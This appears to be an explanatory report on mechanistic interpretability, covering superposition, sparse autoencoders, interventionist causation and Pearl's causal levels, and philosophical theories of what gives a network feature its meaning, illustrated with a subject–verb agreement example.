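# What interpretability findings show about a neural network's internal features: causal role, meaning and generality

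## Features and the three claims made about them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The networks discussed here are mostly language models, which take a stretch of text and compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, often billions of them, and nobody specifies what any one weight is for. Researchers therefore look for parts of the trained network's computation that vary with something recognisable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and give those parts names. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to establish how such parts produce the output.

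Naming part of a neural network "honesty" suggests that the part affects the network's output, that it concerns honesty rather than, say, a formal tone, and that it would also be found with other prompts or in another model. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Activations, neurons and directions

While a network processes an input, it computes a great many intermediate numbers, its activations. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before and turns it into a new list. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal standards for interpretability, write this as

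$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$$

where $x$ is the input, $f^{(l)}$ is the function that layer $l$ applies, and $a^{(l)}$ is the list that comes out. A list of numbers is a vector, so one can picture it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries.

Current language models are mostly transformers, and a transformer layer adds to a running total. For each token the network keeps one vector, the residual stream. The layer's attention heads bring in information from other token positions. Its multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety,

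$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(h_{l-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_l(h'_l)$$

with $h'_l$ standing for the stream after attention has made its addition. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can pick one out and alter it while leaving the others in place.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies grammar in pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token. Each layer has 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, so the model has about 131,000 MLP neurons in all. Current frontier models are far larger.

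A neuron is a single entry in one of these lists. A direction is a fixed set of weights over all the entries, and its value on a given input is the weighted sum of those entries. If the activation is (3, 4), the first neuron has the value 3, while the direction (0.6, 0.8) has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A neuron is a special case of a direction, with all the weight on one entry. A subspace is the set of all weighted combinations of one or more directions. One direction gives a line, and two independent directions give a plane.

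Single neurons deserve special attention in some parts of a network but not in others. Inside an MLP, the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, which sets the individual entries apart from other directions. The residual stream has no such step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains the consequence with a thought experiment. If we transform such a space linearly and undo the transformation in the weights that follow, the model behaves identically, although every entry now holds something else. So there is no reason to expect a given entry of the residual stream to stand for anything in particular.

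### Why researchers turned from neurons to directions

Early researchers hoped to find neurons that each respond to one recognisable thing, and some neurons do. Many others appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, such as legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Researchers dispute how far this appearance is correct. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

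Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network, which they trained to pass five synthetic input quantities of unequal importance through a two-dimensional space. When all five were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

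Representing five quantities in two dimensions makes them interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a quantity with value 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on the other two directions. A following operation that sets negative numbers to zero removes the negative readings. The positive ones do little harm as long as few quantities are present at once. The trade-off between capacity and interference is much better in spaces with thousands of dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

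If real language models store information this way, each neuron overlaps with many feature directions, so we would expect polysemantic neurons. But Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over from toy networks to real ones, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis four years later. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons for every feature. They also treat the underlying assumption that concepts correspond to directions as an approximation with known exceptions.

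### How a sparse autoencoder works

Supposing the directions exist, someone has to find them, and the most common tool since 2023 is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, much simpler network. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record the activations at one place, and train the SAE to rebuild each recorded vector from a few active units out of many. Each unit is called a latent. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version, which in slightly different notation is

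$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The encoder turns the activation $a$ into latent values $z$, using a function $\sigma$ that typically sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{a}$. Training minimises $L$, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latent values. Researchers usually fix the decoder directions at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making the latents sparser.

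To see what the penalty does, suppose the activation is (3, 4), three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the decoder bias is zero, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The first two latents can rebuild the activation exactly with the values 3 and 4, for a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. The third can do it alone with the value 5, for a loss of 0.5, so training favours the single latent. A value of 4.95 is slightly better than 5, with a squared error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.495, for a loss of 0.4975. With $\lambda$ at 4, the best value drops to 3 and the squared error rises to 4. With $\lambda$ at 10 or more, the best value is zero, so the SAE's reconstruction is also zero.

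A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents. For example, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) use four times as many latents as the activation has entries and let 64 be active at a time. They describe the aim as finding directions that each correspond to a meaningful feature used by the model. However, the standard SAE loss has terms only for reconstruction and sparsity, not for whether a latent is meaningful or how the language model later uses the activation.

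### What researchers do with a candidate

Once researchers have a neuron, a direction, a subspace or an SAE latent in view, they can study it in several ways.

- Probing trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property from activations; where it succeeds, the property is decodable.
- Describing a feature means collecting the inputs on which it is most active and having a person or another language model write a label that fits them.
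- Ablation removes a feature's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what happens to the output.
- Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation in one run with the value it had in a run on a different input.
- Steering adds a chosen direction, multiplied by some strength, to the activations in order to push the output one way.
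- Fitting a causal model tests for causal abstraction: whether a simple model with a few named variables correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the matching parts of the network.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find the subspace that behaves like one such variable under patching.

### What counts as a feature

Authors disagree about what a feature is. For Joshi and colleagues, "a feature is simply a subspace" of a space of activations (or of some transformed version of them), and whether it means anything is an empirical question. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to that concept's presence or expression. A direction that tracks plural subjects perfectly but has no causal effect would be a feature under the first definition but not the second.

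Other papers define a feature as something in the input. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines it as a property of the input that humans can interpret and that the activations encode. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes it as a pattern in the input data and calls the direction that encodes the pattern the feature vector. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the notion "central yet elusive" and instead defines features as units of representation that cannot be broken down further.

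Elhage and colleagues had already tried three definitions of a feature and found fault with each. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems wrong because it would include "cat plus car". The second requires features to be understandable to humans, which would exclude any unfamiliar chemical structure that a protein-folding network might rely on. They leaned towards the third, which defines features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, but admitted that it is slightly circular.

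So "we found a plural-subject feature" can mean that someone chose a subspace, that they found both a correlation and a causal effect, or that the network represents something in particular. This report uses the geometric definition because it assumes the least. A feature is a part of the internal state that someone has singled out for study, whether or not it means anything. Its content is what it represents, if anything, and its label is the words someone attaches to it as a hypothesis about that content.

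### The keys near the cabinet

After the words "The keys near the cabinet", a language model should continue with "are", because the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) used a nearly identical sentence to illustrate that the nouns in between are irrelevant and that any number of words can separate subject and verb. The task suits interpretability research because the right answer is always clear and changing one word reverses it.

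Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a middle layer of a model and finds a latent with an activation of 5 after "The keys near the cabinet" and 0 after "The key near the cabinet". After the plural version, the model gives "are" a probability of 0.40 and "is" a probability of 0.05. The natural logarithm of their ratio, about 2.1, measures how strongly the model favors "are" over "is". After the singular version, "is" is more likely than "are". The latent seems to cause the model to predict "are", and the researcher labels it "plural subject".

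She is now close to making three claims. The first is that the latent is causally relevant, meaning that if she changed it and let the rest of the computation run as usual, the figure of 2.1 would change too. The second is that the label "plural subject" correctly describes what the latent means. She may also assume that the finding holds for other sentences, for a newly trained SAE, or for other models.

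Researchers make the same three claims about real findings. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) assembled SAE latents into a causal graph for subject–verb agreement. Yao and colleagues traced much of this behaviour in pythia-1b to a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. To test its causal role, they replaced the circuit's activations with average values, which cut the preference for the correct verb by 78%. Swapping in activations from the sentence with the opposite number moved the preference 83% of the way to that sentence's. As for meaning, they call ten of the neurons "plural detectors" because they are highly active on plural subjects and about as active on singular subjects as on non-nouns. As for generality, the circuit also controlled agreement across relative clauses and in sentences from Wikipedia, but it failed when they appended an adverb to the template.

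Papers do not always distinguish these claims. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use out of habit, so the figure measures ambiguity more than error. The ambiguity matters because any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false.

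Suppose a latent responds only to the word "keys" and raises the probability of "are", because "are" often followed "keys" in the training text. Setting the latent to zero changes the verb, so it has a causal role. But it does not mean "plural subject", since it does not activate after "The dogs near the cabinet". Latents with large effects can also fail to recur in another SAE. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. Of the top 50, an average of 47 had no close match in a second SAE trained on the same activations from a different random start. They attribute this to a few unusually large activations and can largely correct for it, but the problem was not visible from the ranking alone.

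A different latent with the same readings might mean "plural subject" without affecting the network's choice of "are". The network might use it only later in the sentence, to choose "their" over "its", while other neurons determine the verb. Ablating it would then leave the 2.1 unchanged. A retrained SAE could also divide the same information among three latents, one each for people, animals and objects, and the original finding would then have no counterpart in the new SAE.

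Finally, a researcher might find a latent with this pattern in ten models, for every noun tried in the frame "The … near the …". The subject is always the first noun in that frame, so a latent for "the first noun is plural" would give the same readings as a latent for "the subject is plural", however many nouns the researcher tried. A phrase like "Near the cabinets, the key" would separate the two, because its first noun is plural and its subject is singular. If the latent follows the first noun, and all ten models determine the verb's form in some other way, then the result is highly repeatable even though "the subject is plural" is the wrong label and the latent has no effect on the verb.

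## What it takes to show that a feature makes a difference

The claim that the latent makes a difference to the verb is a causal one. The account of causation that best fits what interpretability researchers do is interventionism, whose best-known versions come from the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On this account, X is causally relevant to Y if some change to X alone would change Y. The underlying idea is that anyone who can change a cause in the right way can change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces this idea through several earlier theories. The interventionist definition makes clear what would have to happen for a causal claim to be true, though it does not reduce causation to something non-causal, since changing X already means causing something.

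### Changing one thing and nothing else

Most of the difficulty in showing that a feature makes a difference lies in changing that feature alone. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. If someone moves the needle by hand, the weather doesn't change, so the reading does not cause the storm. But this test only works if they choose the needle's position independently of the air pressure, for instance at random. Someone who checks the pressure first and sets the needle to match will find that low readings and storms still go together.

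Drug trials can also mislead because patients may recover because being treated encourages them, even if the drug does nothing. The experimenter's action then affects recovery, but not through the drug. Interventionists therefore require a "surgical" change, meaning one that affects the outcome only through the variable in question.

In the running example, replacing "keys" with "key" in the prompt changes the latent from 5 to 0 and the verb from "are" to "is". The replacement also changes many other activations, so this result does not show that the latent affected the verb. An earlier component might detect the plural, activate the latent, and separately determine the verb. To test whether the latent affects the verb, a researcher can run the network as far as the latent, overwrite its value, and let the remaining computation proceed as usual.

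Even then, the edit may do more than she intended. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to play chess while doing part of its reasoning in vectors that it feeds back into itself, instead of in written words. Normally, 61% of the final model's moves were legal. Replacing the vectors with random noise of matching magnitude, or with one fixed vector for every board, made no detectable difference, but replacing them with exact zeros cut the figure to 9%. Noise also destroys whatever the vectors contain about the board, so the collapse must have come from something else about the zeros. Someone who had tried only zeros could easily have concluded that the model relies on that information. This result comes from one model and one independent researcher, but the same ambiguity can arise whenever a replacement value is unusual for the network.

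### Specificity and stability

The standard of "some change" is easy to meet inside a neural network, because most activations feed into a great deal of later computation. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that interventions on individual neurons reveal a causal link to all downstream neurons, so a map of these links just reproduces the network's architecture. If moving the latent from 5 to 4 changes the log ratio of "are" to "is" from 2.10 to 2.09, the latent is causally relevant by the definition above, but almost nobody would care about such a small effect. It is more interesting to ask how large, specific and stable the effect is, and these are all matters of degree.

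Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, connects specificity with influence, which concerns whether different values of the cause go with different values of the effect, and with how closely the relationship approaches the ideal of one cause with one effect. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, applies specificity to cases in which a single protein triggers the formation of an entire body part. Such a protein only permits the process, whereas an instructive cause helps determine what the process produces.

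Neural networks can contain permissive causes too. Suppose a latent responds whenever a verb should come next, and that setting it to zero cuts the probability of "are" from 0.40 to 0.04 and that of "is" from 0.05 to 0.005. A researcher who measures only the probability of "are" will see a large effect. But the log ratio of the two probabilities stays at about 2.1, because both fell by a factor of ten. The latent helps determine whether a verb comes next, but not which form it takes. A more specific cause of grammatical number would shift the log ratio step by step as its value rose from 0 to 5, while leaving the overall probability of a verb roughly unchanged.

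Woodward also discusses proportionality, which concerns whether the description of a cause includes irrelevant detail. Replacing a whole layer's activations with those from the singular sentence would probably switch the verb, but those activations also carry information unrelated to number. The claim that this layer's activations determine the verb would then be true but far too coarse.

A causal relationship is stable to the extent that it continues to hold when background conditions change. For the latent, these conditions include the rest of the prompt and the other activations. The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in pythia-1b was fairly stable, although adding an adverb broke it. There is no natural threshold at which a relationship becomes stable, so researchers need to report the range of conditions they tested along with the effect.

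### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises as seeing, doing and imagining. The first level is association, such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. The second is intervention, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. The third is counterfactual and concerns what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a person whose headache went away after she took aspirin would have recovered without it.

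In the running example, let $h$ be the latent's value, let $y$ be whichever of "are" and "is" the model assigns the higher probability, and let $x_0$ be the prompt "The keys near the cabinet". The notation $do(h=0)$ means setting the latent to zero, regardless of the value the network would have computed.

| Level | Quantity | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y=\text{are} \mid h=5)$ | Is "are" more common when the latent is at 5? | The latent predicts the verb. |
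| Intervention | $P(y=\text{are} \mid do(h=0))$ | Does "are" become less common if someone sets the latent to 0 in every prompt? | Changing the latent changes the verb overall, for prompts like those tested. |
| Counterfactual | $y_{h \leftarrow 0}(x_0)$ | The model favored "are" after this prompt. Would it have favored "is" if the latent had been 0? | The latent made the difference in this run. |

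Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence at one level does not support claims at the next. For example, an association does not establish what an intervention would do. Suppose a researcher runs the model on 100 sentences, half of them with plural subjects. The latent is at 5 for every plural subject and 0 for every singular one, and the model always favors the correct verb, so it favors "are" in exactly the 50 sentences where the latent is at 5. These observations would be the same whether the latent determines the verb or only correlates with it. If the latent determines the verb, setting it to 0 in all 100 sentences will reduce the number in which the model favors "are" from 50 to 0. The number will stay at 50 if the latent only correlates with the verb.

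Researchers usually report interventional results as averages, which may not answer a counterfactual question about a particular sentence. Suppose that setting the latent to zero leaves the average log ratio unchanged. The latent might have no effect in any sentence, or it might raise the log ratio by 1 in half the plural sentences and lower it by 1 in the other half. The average alone doesn't show whether the latent mattered after "The keys near the cabinet".

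Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with refusal. If a researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If overwriting the activations changes the refusal rate, the intervention has an effect under the tested conditions, but this does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention would work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). For the counterfactual level, they take one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and ask what change to the activations would have caused a refusal. Although this is the highest level, an answer covers only that run and does not by itself generalise to another prompt.

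They also think that activation patching falls short of the counterfactual level. Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps: abduction infers the unobserved factors behind what happened, action changes the variable of interest, and prediction works out the consequences with the inferred factors held fixed. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have produced if its layer-5 activation had been the one for "The Colosseum is in". They say that standard patching performs the action but lacks the causal model needed for abduction and prediction.

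### Rerunning the network

Nobody can rerun the afternoon on which someone took an aspirin, so we have to infer what would have happened without it. This limit doesn't seem to apply to a trained neural network, because a researcher can run it again on the same prompt, with the same weights, and change one activation.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) formalises this by treating a network as a causal model with no randomness inside. In a network with two hidden layers, the input determines the first layer's activations, these determine the second layer's, and those determine the output. The input is the only exogenous variable, meaning one whose value comes from outside the model. The input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output, so randomness enters only through the choice of which inputs and interventions to test. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*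 (2025) explains that Pearl's own treatment of counterfactuals also assumes a deterministic domain in which all the uncertainty lies in the exogenous variables. For the language model, the exogenous variable is the prompt, which the researcher already has, so there is nothing left to infer by abduction.

The other two steps are equally simple. Write the log ratio as $g(h, r(x))$, where $r(x)$ is everything else that the later computation receives, including whatever part of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the original run, the log ratio was

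$$g(5, r(x_0)) = 2.1$$

To find what it would have been with the latent at 0, the researcher computes $g(0, r(x_0))$. The value of $r(x_0)$ stays the same because the edit changes nothing upstream. If the result is −0.3, she has directly computed a fact about the network, which is that the model would have favored "is".

If the model picks its next token at random, the random draw is a second exogenous variable, so the researcher has to record it and reuse it. She also has to decide what "if the latent had been 0" means. *The Tangled Web They Weave* describes counterfactual ablations that change the input and run it through the unchanged network. This keeps the network within its normal operation, but other activations may change along with the one of interest, so it measures something different from overwriting a single value.

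With these details settled, the objection succeeds for claims about activations. The usual order of difficulty is reversed, because the researcher first obtains an answer for each prompt and then averages the answers to estimate the interventional effect. She would notice the opposing effects of +1 and −1 by looking at individual sentences. Joshi and colleagues define a counterfactual output as the output under an intervention with all other external factors fixed, which is exactly what a rerun computes. They leave some room for this, since they list as an open question when patching coincides with counterfactual conditioning in transformers.

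### From activations to concepts

Suppose the researcher claims that the model would have favored "is" if it had represented the subject as singular. The rerun supports this claim only if setting the latent to 0 amounts to representing the subject as singular, which is part of what she is trying to show.

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) treats this link as something researchers must supply in addition to a model's formal structure. It defines an interpretation as a partial mapping from the model's variables and their values to human concepts. For example, a variable in an image model might correspond to brightness, with 0 meaning dark and 1 meaning bright. The proposed interpretation of the latent maps it to the subject's number, with 0 meaning singular and 5 meaning plural. Someone else could map it to the number of the first noun. Both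 mappings are compatible with the same weights, activations and rerun after "The keys near the cabinet".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress how unusual it is that researchers can observe a network exactly, reproduce every experiment perfectly and intervene anywhere to arbitrarily high precision, but still not understand it. The paper's explanation is that the relevant variables are generally not neurons or weights, so researchers have to posit them, much as physicists posited subatomic particles.

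The choice of variables can determine whether something counts as a cause. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same network has many causal models that reproduce its output. A trivial one puts the entire computation in a single hidden variable. A change of basis, which replaces the variables with combinations of them, produces another model that is just as faithful.

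Whether changing one quantity "alone" makes a difference depends on which other quantities are held fixed. Suppose the log ratio is the sum of two internal quantities, $u = 1.5$ and $v = 0.6$. Setting $v$ to zero while holding $u$ fixed lowers the log ratio from 2.1 to 1.5, so $v$ makes a difference. Another researcher describes the same computation using $p = u + v$ and $q = v$, so the log ratio is just $p$. Setting $q$ to zero while holding $p$ fixed leaves the log ratio at 2.1, so $q$ makes no difference, even though $q$ and $v$ are the same quantity. The results differ because holding $p$ fixed forces $u$ to rise from 1.5 to 2.1.

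Both researchers can run their edits exactly, but neither result shows which description is better. The architecture sometimes favors one description, as it does for MLP neurons. For directions in the residual stream and for SAE latents, what it means to change one "alone" depends on which other directions or latents the researcher chooses to hold fixed. Identifiability is the question of how far further evidence can narrow that choice.

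I think this is the part of Joshi and colleagues' argument that survives the objection.

Rerunning a network with an activation changed shows what the network would have done had that activation been different, but it does not by itself show that a particular concept made the difference.

### How papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues' annotation study measured how often claims in interpretability papers are worded more strongly than the methods support. It covered 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, drawn from major machine learning and language processing venues, their workshops, and preprints. Of the 186 claims, one came from a conceptual analysis with no method to classify. Each of the other 185 received one level for its method and one for its wording. Among methods, probing counted as association, while ablation, patching and steering counted as intervention. For wording, "predicts"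 and "is decodable from" counted as associational, "mediates" and "causally affects" as interventional, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual.

| Wording compared with method | Claims | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stronger | 86 | 46.5% | An ablation study reports that a component affects the output. |
| One level stronger | 76 | 41.1% | A patching study reports that it has found "the circuit". |
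| Two levels stronger | 23 | 12.4% | A probing study reports that the model "encodes" a property. |

Overall, 53.5% of the claims used wording stronger than the method supports (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The rate was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts does not explain it. It averaged 64% in the 16 papers on circuit discovery and 35% in the 7 applied papers, but these samples are small. The overall rate fell to 47% under a more lenient coding, which excused 12 claims whose wording was too strong only because of a definite article or a conventional verb.

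These percentages are uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced the main annotations. People defined the levels, reviewed the worked examples and arranged for 43 claims to be checked against the original papers, and 84% of those claims needed no correction. When seven language models, including Opus 4.5, classified all the claims again from a fixed prompt, the share with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% depending on the model. The figure for Opus 4.5 dropped to 41.9%.

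The models agreed only moderately on the wording. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.66 for the method's level but 0.56 for the wording's level, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. All seven models agreed about the wording of only 34.4% of the claims. Their agreement may also reflect biases they share from similar training data. The researchers did not formally stratify their sample, so the results may not represent the field.

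How the paper classifies "encodes" and "represents" matters most. Its codebook treats both as counterfactual, but its checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" under association. A probing study that uses the word "encodes" therefore has a two-level gap between its claim and its evidence under the codebook, but no gap under the checklist. The two also differ on interchange interventions, which the codebook classifies as interventional and the checklist as counterfactual.

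Neither classification of "represents" seems right. In sentences like "The keys near the cabinet", where the first noun is also the subject, a latent that tracks the number of the first noun could change the verb in every rerun without representing the number of the subject. To justify the word "represents", a patching study therefore still needs evidence about the feature's content, which more counterfactuals about the same verb in the same sentences would not provide.

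## What it takes for a feature to mean something

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which does the representing, from its content, which is what the vehicle represents. On a map, a blue line is the vehicle and a river is the content. In a neural network, the vehicle might be a neuron or a direction, and the content might be a property of the input.

Definitions of "feature" differ partly because some refer to the vehicle and others to the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, which introduces this distinction to interpretability researchers, gives examples of both uses from Elhage and colleagues. Under the geometric definition, a feature is only a vehicle.

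Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the distinction between vehicles and contents separates two lines of research. Researchers studying vehicles ask, for example, whether a model stores grammatical number in one neuron or along a direction, while those studying contents ask whether it represents causal facts about the world or only how words are distributed in text. A theory of content has to explain why a given vehicle represents cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

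### The soprano and the thermostat

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave an example of something that has a meaning and an effect, but doesn't have the effect because of its meaning. A soprano sings a plea on a high note and a glass shatters. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes him on her words: "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect." The glass would also have shattered if she had sung nonsense syllables at the same pitch and volume.

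The latent in the running example could be like the soprano's words. It might carry information about plural subjects but raise the probability of "are" only because its direction happens to line up with the weights that produce "are". Setting it to zero would then change the verb, but wouldn't show whether the latent's connection to plural subjects matters.

Later layers of a network do the same arithmetic whatever the numbers stand for, so one could object that meaning never makes a difference inside the network. Dretske's answer distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. When a thermostat turns on a furnace, the triggering cause is the drop in temperature. The structuring cause explains why the thermostat's internal state is connected to the furnace. Someone wired it that way because that state varies with the temperature of the room. What the state indicates therefore helps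 explain what it does, even though the switching is purely electrical.

Training can form the connections in a neural network. Suppose training strengthened the path from the latent to "are" because the latent tended to be active when the subject was plural. That correlation then helps explain why the latent now affects the verb. A direction that makes "are" more likely by accident lacks this history, although an experiment on the trained network might give the same result for both.

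*Dretske and the causality of reasons* mostly criticizes this theory. It argues that a person who acts for a reason can consider what to do, whereas a thermostat only reacts. But it concedes that the theory may work for physical phenomena, which is enough to apply it to the latent.

### What could give a feature its content

Almost every feature carries information about many things, which is a problem for the simplest theory of meaning, that a feature represents whatever it carries information about. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 sentences, half with plural subjects. Of the 500 plural subjects, 480 end in -s, and so do 20 of the 500 singular ones. A feature that tracks grammatical number perfectly will also predict whether the subject ends in -s in 960 of the 1,000 sentences. It therefore carries a lot of information about spelling, even if nothing in the network uses it to process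 spelling.

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) also notes that information in this sense is always true, while a representation can be false. A rock conveys information about its surroundings just as a thermometer does, but only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature, so only the thermometer can misrepresent it. If the latent is sometimes active after "bus", someone who holds a pure information theory can't call this a mistake and has to say that the latent indicates "plural subject, or sometimes bus".

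Unlike Dretske, Jerry Fodor tried to account for error without appealing to functions. On his theory, the response to "bus" is an error if it depends on the response to plural subjects but not the other way round. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that neither Fodor's theory nor Dretske's achieves what its author hoped.

**Functions from selection or training.** On a second family of theories, a feature represents what its history has given it the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan developed a theory of this kind for evolved organisms. Nicholas Shea's version also covers learning. On his account, a feature's correlation with something matters when it helps explain how the system performs a task, and selection or learning has made that performance stable. A latent that is active after "bus" could, on this view, be failing to do what training shaped it to do.

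A signal's history may not be enough to settle what it represents. Some cells in a frog's visual system respond to small, dark, moving things, and the frog snaps at them. In a pond these are mostly flies, but in a laboratory the frog will also snap at pellets. The cells could represent flies, food, or small dark moving things. Millikan focuses on the parts of the animal that use the signal. These benefit only if the frog catches food, so on her view the signal means something like "food" and is wrong about the pellet. Karen Neander focuses on the parts that produce the signal, which respond to size, darkness and movement. On her view the signal is correct about the pellet, although snapping at it does the frog no good. Fodor objected that natural selection can't settle which description is right. If nearly all the small dark moving things in the pond are flies, a mechanism for catching one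 is also a mechanism for catching the other.

The same problem arises for the latent. The computation that produces its value may respond to plural subjects, but pretraining optimizes the model to predict the next token. The latent might therefore mean "a plural verb comes next" under a theory that focuses on how later layers use it.

Researchers are better placed here than biologists, because they know the training objective and can often search the training text for sentences that fit one of the two descriptions but not the other. However, Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and that people want to explain how models perform on tasks they weren't trained for. It may therefore not always be clear which function matters.

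**Role in the computation.** A third approach ties a feature's meaning to what it does inside the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett's view that content "must be a function of its function in the system". This approach works well for intermediate quantities that correspond to nothing in the input, such as a count of how many times the network has repeated a step.

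The same computation can represent different things. The paper discusses a circuit in which one variable records whether two inputs match. If the inputs represent faces, the variable can represent that they show the same expression, but an identical computation on inputs that represented shoes would represent that the shoes match. So a variable's role determines what it represents only once something else has determined what the inputs represent. If a feature's content depends on all its connections, it also follows that two models with slightly different connections never represent quite the same thing, which makes it hard to say that both have a feature for plural subjects.

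Williams and colleagues mention a related family of theories, in which relations among internal states mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. The usual objection is that one structure can mirror many different things.

**Labels as useful summaries.** Finally, one could hold that a label is just a short description that helps people predict or control the network, and that there is no further fact about what the feature means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that networks contain explanations for researchers to find, but even they hold that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and goals. For example, the label "plural subject" might be precise enough for someone who wants to change a verb but too crude for someone who wants a guarantee about every sentence.

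The main objection is that a label can be useful for the wrong reason. In the 1,000 sentences above, "noun ending in -s" predicts the latent 96% of the time. That label would work well until the text contained many irregular plurals.

### Harding's three conditions

Without choosing between these theories, Harding shows how researchers could test language models for three conditions on representation that many philosophers accept. The conditions are that an activation pattern carries information about a property, that the system uses this information to perform its task, and that the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions.

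**Information.** To test for information, a researcher trains a probe to predict the property from the activations. Let $Z$ be the subject's number and $h$ the activation. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the number before anyone looks at the activation and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The probe's expected loss can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty. If half the subjects are plural, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activation carries at least 0.9 bits of information about number. By the same measure, the latent in the 1,000 sentences carries about 0.76 bits about whether the noun ends in -s.

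To test whether a model uses the information in a latent, a researcher removes that information and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. Removing the information means making the predictions of a probe that reads the latent less certain, and setting the latent to zero may not do that. Suppose the probe gives a 99% probability of a plural subject when the latent is at 5, and 1% when it is at 0. Changing the latent from 5 to 0 makes the probe predict the opposite answer with the same certainty. The researcher would need a value at which the probe gives 50%, perhaps about 2.5, though the network might rarely produce such a value on its own.

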